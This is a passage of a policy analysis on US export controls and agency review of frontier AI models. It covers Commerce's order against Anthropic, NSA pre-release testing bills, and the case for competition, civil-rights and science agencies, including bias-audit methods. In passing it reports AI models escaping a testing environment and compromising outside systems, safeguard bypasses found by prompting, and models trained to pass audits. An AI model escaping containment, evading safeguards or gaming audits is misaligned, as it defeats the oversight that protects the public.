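Even given Kessler's testimony, people outside Commerce may have had a say before the letter went out. Sacks described the decision as the administration's, and Reddie writes of a "frenzied process" inside it. But there was no formal review in which State, Defense and Energy would have had to take a position and give reasons. The objections at the hearing were mostly about this lack of a regular procedure. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly arrive in private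 letters to single companies, when they should be in public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

On 23 June, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists among its claims that the government had gone beyond what ECRA allows. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress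 has exempted from some controls.

Legion's lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left open both that question and whether remote use is an export.

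A future plaintiff could easily run into the same difficulty. A letter can stop a company's business in an afternoon, and Commerce can withdraw the letter before a judge has ruled. A customer who sued may then have little reason to continue. The company that received the letter has a stronger interest in a ruling, but it also has to negotiate with Commerce for permission to resume business, and Anthropic chose to negotiate.

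### The executive order and voluntary testing

President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government certain powerful models, called "covered frontier models", up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also agree on "trusted partners" who get early access. Axios reported an August deadline for the agencies to create a formal process for assessing what such models can do in cyberattacks. The order also provides for a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

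Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that this order was the current framework for frontier models and that he expected more rules to follow. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward if it preferred not to. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers are free to stay out of the framework, but his answer suggested that BIS might restrict the models of those that do.

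OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request, without receiving a letter. On 26 June, the same day that Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. It delayed the full public launch, so the result was, for the moment, much the same as the second letter had produced for Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

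Anthropic says that while officials were developing the approach in the order, it dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, Commerce (including CAISI) and "relevant national security agencies". This list covers only one company's contacts, and the order may give other agencies work that Anthropic had no part in. The group is still wider than the four departments that decide on licences. It includes an office for science policy and a department for economic policy, but no agency responsible for competition or civil rights.

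Commerce also reportedly drafted a rule on Chinese open models, but the government halted it internally. Export-control law would be a poor basis for keeping such models out of the United States, because an American who downloads weights from a Chinese laboratory is importing them. Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which concerns foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information and communications technology, would fit better. Harvard Law Review notes that this order was designed for imports, which is one reason it would have been an awkward basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

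## The case for leaving the decision to security agencies

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), already gives an intelligence agency one of the main decisions about powerful AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director consults the White House's cyber and science advisers, the Defense Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, but does not need their agreement. The order does not mention the Federal Trade Commission or the National Science Foundation.

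This arrangement is voluntary for developers, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Several members of Congress want to give security agencies firmer powers over the release of models or over export licences in general. They mostly write bills that leave out competition, civil-rights and science agencies, and rarely argue openly against including them. Their reasons come from debates about chips and hosted models as well as weights.

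### A release cannot be undone

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that plans to publish the weights of a model. Tests show that the model could help someone make biological weapons. Engineers have added safeguards to stop it from answering such requests, but the company's scientists disagree about whether the safeguards will hold. The executives publish the weights anyway, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The government can then do very little, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights.

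Wasil and colleagues conclude that most of the government's effort should go into prevention. For the few models that pose a credible risk to national security, they suggest the government could ban open release or require the developer to show before release that the risk is acceptably low.

The argument depends on officials being able to correct a mistaken delay, by letting the developer publish later, but not a mistaken release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay costs the model's users $50 million and that publishing a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm. A month of review is then worth its cost if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing that harm. The harm figure should exclude anything people could already do with other models, which may make it much smaller.

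This argument is stronger for published weights than for hosted models, which a developer can switch off. But it only supports deciding before release and doesn't show who should decide, since a science agency representing researchers who need the weights would also have to give its views before then.

Two bills would require a security review before release. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026) would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill also covers models that someone could modify to make them dangerous, as any user could do with open weights. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the House bill, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA full access to test whether a model could help with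 cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Warner's bill would let the NSA advise a developer but not forbid a release. A developer that skipped the review would face a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, which a large AI company could afford. It could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model within seven days of a warning and giving the NSA access, but withdrawal would be too late for open weights because others could already have downloaded them.

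The length of the review also matters. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft of the June order called for up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, even 90 days might not be enough to find the way around the safeguards.

Senate negotiators have considered a draft that would go further and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But Congress has been slow to act. Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

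*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration has exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review. If so, officials are reviewing the models a developer could withdraw after release and skipping those it could not, which is hard to defend if one accepts the argument from irreversibility.

### Secret evidence

Some evidence about a model would help an enemy if officials published it. An intercepted message might show that a foreign intelligence service is using the model, but publishing the message could reveal how the NSA got it. A list of software flaws the model has found would help hackers until somebody fixes the flaws. The June order accordingly calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities.

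Officials may have had secret evidence in the Anthropic case. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Politico report that the NSA had verified the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. It also cites a Semafor report that the order rested partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access. If the Semafor report is right, officials had a reason to act that they could not easily explain in public.

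That is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to exclude other agencies. Warner's own bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board that includes outside experts, some from AI companies, and the Secretary of Commerce would sponsor each member for a Top Secret clearance. Antitrust lawyers at the Justice Department can get clearances for this work too.

People who favour a small group can reply that every additional reader is another possible leak, and that a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular document. Warner's bill lets agencies withhold specific items from cleared board members. The argument is reasonable for intercepted messages, which few people need to read, but less convincing for test results, because the developer often has similar ones. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by writing prompts, without any classified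 information.

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to comply. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The government could publish the rules and still keep its test questions secret.

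### Emergencies

The export lawyer Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious response to a dangerous bypass: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". If attackers may already be using a hosted model, officials cannot wait 90 days for the licensing committees.

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that might cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office says the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Lieu had also signed the June letter asking Commerce to justify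 its order against Anthropic, so someone can support emergency powers and still want officials to explain how they use them.

Speed matters much less when a developer plans to publish weights. The file stays on the developer's servers while officials review it, so the danger to the public does not grow during the review. Once the weights are out, a fast order achieves little. The government therefore cannot claim that it has no time to consult when it makes its decision before a planned release. Theft is an exception, because officials may have only hours to help stop hackers who are copying the weights.

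Even in a real emergency, an argument based on speed alone would justify excluding not only the Federal Trade Commission but also the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Commerce excluded those three departments when it sent its letter to Anthropic.

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objects to such letters for this reason. In April 2026 he said they lead to national security decisions "without a voice from the Department of War and State", according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

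In June McCaul proposed an amendment, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), that would put the letters through the same interagency process as licences. Each letter would lapse after 60 days unless Commerce, after consulting State, Defense and Energy, turned it into a published regulation. McCaul is evidently willing to give up some speed for a wider discussion among security agencies. A time limit could also work without putting each letter through the interagency process first. A few officials could stop an urgent danger at once, and a larger group could then decide whether to continue the restriction.

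### What extra seats would cost

Each new agency that can appeal a decision makes a delay more likely. In a House debate, Representative Susan Wild, a Democrat, complained that Commerce, State, Defense or Energy could each hold up a licence by escalating it (Congressional Record, *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, 2024). Suppose each department appealed 5 percent of decisions, independently of the others. With four departments, about 19 percent of decisions would go to a higher committee (1 − 0.95^4), and with seven, about 30 percent would. Real departments' appeals wouldn't be independent, but adding departments would probably still lead to more appeals.

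Adding voting members would also change which agencies could form a majority. On a committee of four, State, Defense and Energy can outvote Commerce. If the Federal Trade Commission, the Civil Rights Division and the National Science Foundation each had a vote, they and Commerce could outvote State, Defense and Energy by four to three. People who already think Commerce is too lenient have good reason to fear this.

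However, both problems come from the right to vote or appeal, and an agency can take part without either right, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA already do. New agencies could also have to meet the existing deadline for objections. Wild put BIS's workload at nearly 40,000 licences a year. Sending all of them to the Federal Trade Commission would be absurd, but decisions about frontier weights would be far rarer.

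The risk of leaks is real but hard to measure. Bloomberg obtained the June letter to Anthropic even though Commerce had not put it through interagency review.

Involving more agencies could strengthen or weaken the influence of lobbying. It gives companies more officials to approach, but when one department decides, a company needs to win over only that department. McCaul, a leading advocate of more power for Defense, says the boards that give BIS technical advice have consisted "solely of industry voices". His bill would add academic researchers as well as national security experts.

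### Who answers for the decision

Wasil and colleagues also worry about unclear responsibility, since an official who hears that a model is dangerous may not know whom to tell. They recommend that the government decide in advance which agency handles which kind of emergency. If a single agency decides on a release, Congress knows whom to question afterwards, whereas seven agencies that all signed can each say that they relied on the others.

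The Anthropic case shows that Congress needs to know the reasons for a decision, as well as who signed it, to hold an official responsible. Lutnick signed the letter, but outsiders could not tell who had judged the bypass dangerous. Kessler credited Commerce's own testing centre, while Politico credited the NSA.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar shortly before the order, in a blog post that Forecast International quotes. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. But he wanted the government to act "in light of third-party assessment", with protections against political favouritism.

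Clear responsibility is a reason to have one decision-maker, but that official can still consult many others before deciding, as the NSA director does under the June order. The same reasoning counts as much against letting Defense, State and Energy decide by majority vote as against giving the Federal Trade Commission a vote.

### Whether economic and scientific effects already count

Supporters of a narrow process can reply that the government does not need new agencies to consider the economy, because Congress has already told the existing ones to do so. In testimony from the Commerce Department (2024), the official in charge of licensing at BIS said the bureau also works to promote American technological leadership and traced this duty to the Export Control Reform Act.

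Congress can also require the existing agencies to consider a new factor without bringing in another agency. In April 2026 a House committee voted 44 to 0 for a bill on competition between exporters. The bill, reproduced in The Lobby News' *Protecting American Competition Act of 2026* (2026), would require BIS to check whether a licence would make one company the first allowed to sell an item to a particular foreign customer. If so, BIS should try to handle competitors' applications promptly. BIS would consult State, Defense and Energy, but not the Federal Trade Commission.

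That bill deals with a narrow problem. If two American companies want to sell the same chip to a buyer in Dubai, BIS should not approve one and then leave the other waiting for a year. The bill does not require BIS to consider whether a control on weights would protect the makers of closed models from open competitors.

Some proposals assign these wider questions directly to security agencies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate models for risks to civil liberties and workers as well as national security, according to FedScoop. An earlier bill from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues would have created an office to put national security first while keeping the American AI industry dominant, as Senator Hassan's office described it.

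Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, told Axios in 2024 that it would become harder to draw a "bright line between national security cases and other use cases". Supporters of the Romney or Hawley approach could answer that one office should therefore consider all the effects together. That office would still need staff who understand those effects. The Energy Department has long experience with dangerous technology, but Congress would have to give it civil-rights lawyers or have it borrow them from the Justice Department.

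### The complaint that Commerce favours business

Some members of Congress think Commerce already gives business too much weight. In 2022 Representative Jim Banks and two colleagues proposed moving export licensing to the Defense Technology Security Administration, an office within the Defense Department. In the bill, they said that Commerce had failed to manage its conflicting duties to protect security and encourage trade, and had approved almost every licence requested for exports to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022). The bill would have moved 20 percent of the funding to that office but none of Commerce's senior executives.

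Banks's proposal weakens the claim that the government already weighs economic effects, because that claim relies partly on having a trade department in charge. If Defense took over, the law would still mention the economy, but the department with the most reason to raise economic concerns would no longer run the process. Supporters of the transfer need another way to make sure Defense hears about harm to industry and science.

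Representative Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, wants a smaller change. In the 2024 debate, he said BIS had denied less than 2 percent of licence applications over six months in 2020 and 2021, and had approved $100 billion worth of licences for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. A low denial rate is weak evidence of leniency, because companies may not bother to apply when they expect a refusal. The approvals for Huawei and SMIC are more troubling, because the Defense Department considers both Chinese military companies.

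McCormick also said that BIS had ignored the other agencies' objections "over half the time". But he cited a 60 percent increase in decisions without consensus, and we can't tell from that figure how common they were.

His bill would have required the Operating Committee, the first of the licensing committees, to decide by majority vote all cases involving Russia and countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The chair, who comes from Commerce, would have broken ties, so Commerce would have lost only if State, Defense and Energy all voted against it. The House passed the bill in 2024. McCormick later introduced another on the same subject, the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 7962* (2026), and a House committee approved it 44 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026).

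McCaul's bill would require BIS to refuse licences for sensitive technology by default and give Defense, State and Energy permanent seats in these decisions. The committee approved it 43 to 1 in April (US House of Representatives, 2026).

At the same meeting, the committee took up H.R. 8036, which would let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy propose export rules to the Export Administration Review Board. This could matter more for model weights than a change in how departments vote on licences, because most weights are not on the control list. A Defense Secretary who wanted to add them could propose a rule to the board, where Commerce has one vote out of four.

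## The case for bringing in competition, civil-rights and science agencies

On 25 March 2024, a group of 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, about open AI models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, organised the letter with Mozilla. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), called for any decision on export controls for AI models to go through a "robust interagency process" that included agencies dealing with competition, science and civil rights, as well as the security agencies.

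The signers seldom agree on technology policy. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Federation of American Scientists, the free-market R Street Institute and the industry group Chamber of Progress. The academics included the computer scientists Percy Liang and Dawn Song, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the law professor Mark Lemley. But the signers weren't a neutral sample, because the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI publish open models and several of the academics do research that depends on such models.

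They had reason to think that controls were coming. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had said in December 2023 that his staff were discussing large language models and that a team was "working on what's the answer". The Atlantic had reported that Commerce was considering a blockade on general-purpose AI programs. Another part of Commerce, the telecommunications agency NTIA, was collecting comments for a report on open weights. Six weeks after the letter, Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said that Commerce was considering limits on closed models. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted open weights, but nothing public shows whether the letter influenced that.

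The signers set out three points of agreement:

- Open models can bring large benefits to competition, research, civil rights and security, and policy should preserve them.
- Officials should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. If someone can already run a disinformation campaign with Photoshop and a closed image generator, officials should count only what the open model adds.
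- Where there is a well-defined marginal risk, the government should choose a remedy that fits it. Enforcing civil-rights or unfair-trade law against a particular harm is likely to work better than restricting general-purpose software.

The signers accepted that openness sometimes makes risks worse. They did not ask for any agency to have a vote, so the objections to extra votes and appeals don't directly apply to their request. They sent copies to the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office, which suggests they had these agencies in mind.

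Raimondo already knew of these interests. According to the Commerce Department's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* (2024), she had recently told a group of AI companies, researchers and advocates that Commerce wanted to manage the risks of open models while keeping their benefits to innovation, safety research and competition. The case for a wider review therefore depends on other agencies knowing things about those benefits that Commerce and the security agencies would miss.

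### Competition

Lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division study who owns shares in AI companies, who supplies their computing power, and which inputs start-ups cannot do without. They can also compel companies to hand over contracts and internal documents that a licence application would not normally include.

The FTC has said more about open weights than any other agency of this kind. In a July 2024 post, its technology staff wrote that open-weight models can drive competition, improve consumer choice and reduce costs (quoted by Jung in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*). The staff added that a model running on a customer's own device can be better for privacy and easier to audit than one on somebody else's server.

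Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made the economic argument to start-up founders the same month. A new AI company normally has to train its own model, which takes enormous amounts of money, chips and data, or buy access from a company that has one. Khan (2024) explained in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* that a company using open weights can skip the training and spend its capital on the product. It is also less vulnerable to a supplier suddenly raising the price of access.

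Suppose a ten-person company runs a tutoring app on an open model, and BIS stops the developer from publishing the next version. The company can keep the old model while its rivals move to better ones, or it can buy access from one of a few large developers, some of which may sell tutoring apps of their own. An engineer at the Defense Department could say how dangerous the new weights are, but probably not how many suppliers the company would have left. The FTC would ask BIS who could still offer an alternative if the weights stayed private, and on what terms.

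Khan warned that open models do not always help competition, because a company may open its systems to attract developers and then close them once those developers depend on them. She also pointed out that a licence can make weights available while forbidding users to compete with the company that made the model, and that criminals use open models to clone voices and make sexual images of people without their consent. If the FTC took these warnings seriously, it might tell BIS that a particular release would do little for competition, which would make a control easier to justify.

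Open weights have an uncertain benefit for competition. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* concluded that they were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because so few companies can afford the computing power. The ten-person company would still benefit, since it wants to use a model rather than train one.

The FTC could also help Commerce judge the companies that bring it warnings. Amazon, whose researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Under Khan, the FTC opened an inquiry into such partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Amazon's ties to Anthropic don't make its finding wrong, but officials who understand such ties can better judge why a company is reporting a danger and what it would gain or lose from a control.

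Another argument for consulting the FTC is that it knows which harms existing law can reach. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology the business uses. *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), from the Washington think tank TechFreedom, argued that this power suits open-weight AI better than licensing does. That is plausible when a company sells a voice-cloning service to fraudsters, but the power is much less useful against a foreign intelligence service that downloads the weights, which is the kind of user export controls are meant to stop.

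The FTC has changed since Khan left in January 2025. Its staff post on open weights is no longer on its website, one of several removals covered in Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. *FTC Focus* (2026), from the law firm Proskauer, describes a commission that takes a more restrained view of its own authority, though the firm does not think enforcement has receded.

Andrew Ferguson, the current chairman, still worries that large AI companies will use regulation against their rivals. In September 2026 he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The week before, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for permission to coordinate with competitors on slowing development. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion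 and did not name the company. But his suspicion applies equally to a developer of closed models that lobbies for controls on open ones, so a Republican FTC might ask BIS much the same question as Khan's would have.

The agency is also still investigating the industry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is looking into the potential dangers of leading laboratories' technology. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

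### Civil rights

Many offices share responsibility for civil rights. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division enforces several of the main laws and coordinates other agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination at work, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles it in lending, and an office in the Department of Housing and Urban Development handles it in rentals and mortgages.

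Civil-rights agencies hear from people who think a machine has treated them unfairly. *When Machines Discriminate* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) points out that companies already use AI to screen job applications and judge whether borrowers are creditworthy. The National Security Agency tests whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, but it has no particular reason to check whether the same model marks down job applicants with distinctively Black names.

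The civil-rights agencies have said much less about open weights than the FTC has, but they have discussed the problem of examining models from outside. According to the Justice Department, its Civil Rights Division held a meeting of federal agencies, including Commerce, in October 2024, at which technologists described how auditing can find and remedy biased algorithms. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Laura Edelson, the division's chief technologist, complained of a "lack of public transparency around how some AI models function". She said that company insiders may be best placed to discover illegal discrimination, and asked them to come forward. An agency that relies on whistleblowers would benefit from being able to examine the model itself.

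### Why an audit can need the weights

Auditors usually test a model for discrimination just by sending it questions. An auditor takes a thousand loan applications, makes two copies of each, writes "male" on one and "female" on the other, and asks the model to rate them all. If the average ratings differ, the model is treating men and women differently. Computer scientists call this black-box testing because the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out.

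A model can respond to sex without reading the word "female", because it may infer it from a first name, a job, a hobby or the style of a personal statement. The auditor can test some of these clues but could never list them all. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying bias. Testing can prove that a model has a fault, but it cannot prove that there is none, even after a thousand good answers.

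An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model on their own computer and see its activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used activations to test for bias.

They first fed a model sentences containing gendered language and recorded its activations at each layer, or stage of the calculation. They then compared the sentences the model associated with women to those it associated with men, and found a direction in the activations that represents gender. This direction, *v*, is called a steering vector.

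Next they gave the model a loan application with no mention of sex and changed its activations, *h*, at one layer:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here v̂ is *v* scaled to length one, and ρ measures how far the model's representation of the application already leans towards "male" or "female". Subtracting ρv̂ removes that lean. The auditor then adds gender back in a chosen amount, λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Everything else in the application stays the same.

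Finally, they ran the rest of the model's calculation for eleven values of λ and fitted a straight line to its predictions. If the line is flat, gender makes no difference to the rating. The steeper it is, the more the model relies on gender.

The experiment used four small open models and 1,000 real credit profiles. The table gives the bias each method found, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model was more likely to predict bad credit for men.

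| Model | Writing "male" or "female" | Using almost exclusively male or female names | Changing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The first two columns are gaps between groups and the last is the slope of a line, so small differences between them mean little. But an auditor who tested only with the words "male" and "female" would have passed Llama and thought that Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, was slightly biased against women. The test with names suggests that both models were biased against men.

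That test didn't require the weights, so someone with ordinary access could have found the same bias if they had thought to test names. With the weights, the auditors could find it without guessing which clue the model was using.

The method is much less reliable on another task, in which the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a sentence in either African American or mainstream English. For the legal model Saul-7B, changing the activations produced a 19.7-point bias against black defendants. When the researchers derived the steering vector from a different set of texts, the bias fell to 4.6 points. When they instead wrote the defendant's race in the prompt, the model convicted black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. A civil-rights lawyer could use such results to decide where to investigate, but would be unwise to present the 19.7-point figure as evidence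 in court.

Access to a model's weights can also help correct bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to choose job applicants for interview. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by race and gender by up to 12 percent. They found such gaps in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, as well as in open ones, without needing the weights. Neutralising race and gender in the models' activations did work, but only whoever runs the model can do this, either the developer or an employer that hosts the model itself.

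Some researchers think auditors can usually do their work without the weights. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always be able to query a model, but that full access is often unnecessary. Black-box results show how the system behaves, and the same test can be used on many models. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to estimate bias from fewer queries using a small stand-in model, although it still takes a lot of computing.

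The signers of the 2024 letter cite Casper and colleagues in support, but that work also supports the harder objection to their case. Auditors may need to work with the weights, but the developer doesn't have to publish them. It could let auditors run tests through a connection that doesn't give them the file, or invite them to a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors visit power plants. Confidentiality contracts like those of financial auditors would further reduce the risk of leaks.

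These arrangements could serve a federal agency well, since it can demand access and has staff to send. They would do less for a local fair-housing group or a newspaper, which the developer can turn away. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires it. Export controls could add another obstacle, since a university team might need a deemed-export licence from BIS before a doctoral student from India could work with controlled weights.

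Civil-rights agencies would ask BIS who could still audit a model if its weights stayed private. BIS might be able to address this by making secure access for auditors a condition of a licence, but it is unlikely to think of that condition if nobody involved in the decision works on discrimination.

### Civil-rights enforcement since 2025

The offices that would ask this question are much weaker than when the signers wrote to Raimondo. The Civil Rights Division had about 400 attorneys before the second Trump administration and 110 by June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Remedies Abandoned*. The fair-housing office shrank from 31 staff to 11. The division told Human Rights Watch that it still addresses unlawful discrimination "wherever it exists" and called the career attorneys who had left "activists".

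The administration has also narrowed what these agencies look for. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. The theory suits AI well because a company that buys a biased model usually doesn't know about the bias. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring is no longer on its website, according to the National Law Review.

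In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate-impact rules unconstitutional, and within weeks the Departments of Transportation and Labor dropped similar rules. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the employment statute still provides for such claims and that workers can bring them in court.

Audits may matter even under the narrower view. The Justice Department still accepts unequal results as evidence of intentional discrimination. A test like Cyberey and colleagues', which is meant to measure whether a model relies on race or sex itself, arguably fits that approach better than comparing outcomes alone.

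However, a seat for the Civil Rights Division would probably achieve little now. The division has few people to spare, and its leaders might not want to raise the concerns that the 2024 signers had in mind. Congress could instead ask for a written assessment, prepared by any agency, of who would lose the ability to audit models. That would depend less on a particular administration's enthusiasm, though the agency would still need staff who know enough to write it.

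### Science

The main science bodies are the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research; and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pay for most federal medical research. Programme officers at the NSF and NIH read thousands of proposals and reports from laboratories, so they can find out which projects use open weights and what the researchers would do without them.

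Science agencies also pay for open tools. The 2024 letter gives the example of the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, which worked with the Energy Department to develop open software for applying AI to cancer research. In August 2025, NSF and the chip company Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists. If BIS restricted models of that kind, one part of the government would be blocking what another had paid for. NSF could warn BIS of this early, though it also has an interest in seeing the projects it funds go ahead.

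Universities depend on model weights released by others because they have little computing power. According to NTIA, Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Few university groups could train a substitute for a large open model they were no longer allowed to use.

Access to a hosted model is enough for some research, such as a survey of how chatbots answer medical questions. But a biologist who wants to retrain a model on unpublished protein data needs the weights, as does a computer scientist who wants to change a model's activations. Researchers also can't exactly repeat an experiment on a hosted model if the developer has since altered or withdrawn the model. Science agencies would therefore ask BIS which projects need the weights and whether it could exempt those projects.

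Of the three groups, science agencies are the closest to having a say in these decisions already. The NSA director has to consult the White House science adviser about covered frontier models, and the Energy Department, which runs large scientific laboratories, reviews export licences. But the department's licensing officials concentrate on nuclear proliferation, and the science adviser's small staff is unlikely to know what a genetics laboratory in Iowa does with an open model. NSF and NIH are better placed to find out how laboratories use these models.

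NSF cancelled many grants in 2025, and its director, who was among those copied on the letter, resigned that April. The White House has nonetheless been friendly to open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release them.

### Civil-rights agencies and exports

Civil-rights agencies have nothing useful to say about most export controls on closed weights, just as the EEOC has nothing useful to say when an American company wants to sell a milling machine to a factory in Turkey. For example, an order that stops OpenAI from sending its weights to a data centre in Dubai doesn't change how an American bank uses the model.

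A control on published weights would in practice stop the developer from publishing them at all, because BIS can't let Americans download a file from a public website while keeping everyone else out. Americans, including groups such as fair-housing organizations, would lose access along with the Chinese army. The more a control affects people inside the United States, the weaker the argument that only officials who deal with foreign threats should consider it.

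Export controls can also cause discrimination directly, because the deemed-export rule requires employers to treat staff differently according to nationality, and some employers go further than the law allows. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Civil Rights Division found that its export-control checks had created unnecessary barriers for non-citizens, including permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. A laboratory under a sudden order like the one Anthropic received, with criminal penalties for mistakes, might well be tempted to keep anyone who seems foreign away from the model. The division could advise BIS on how to word an order so that companies don't overreact.

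It seems reasonable, then, to consult civil-rights agencies about controls on open weights and about orders that restrict a laboratory's own staff, but not about ordinary licences.

### Independent commissions

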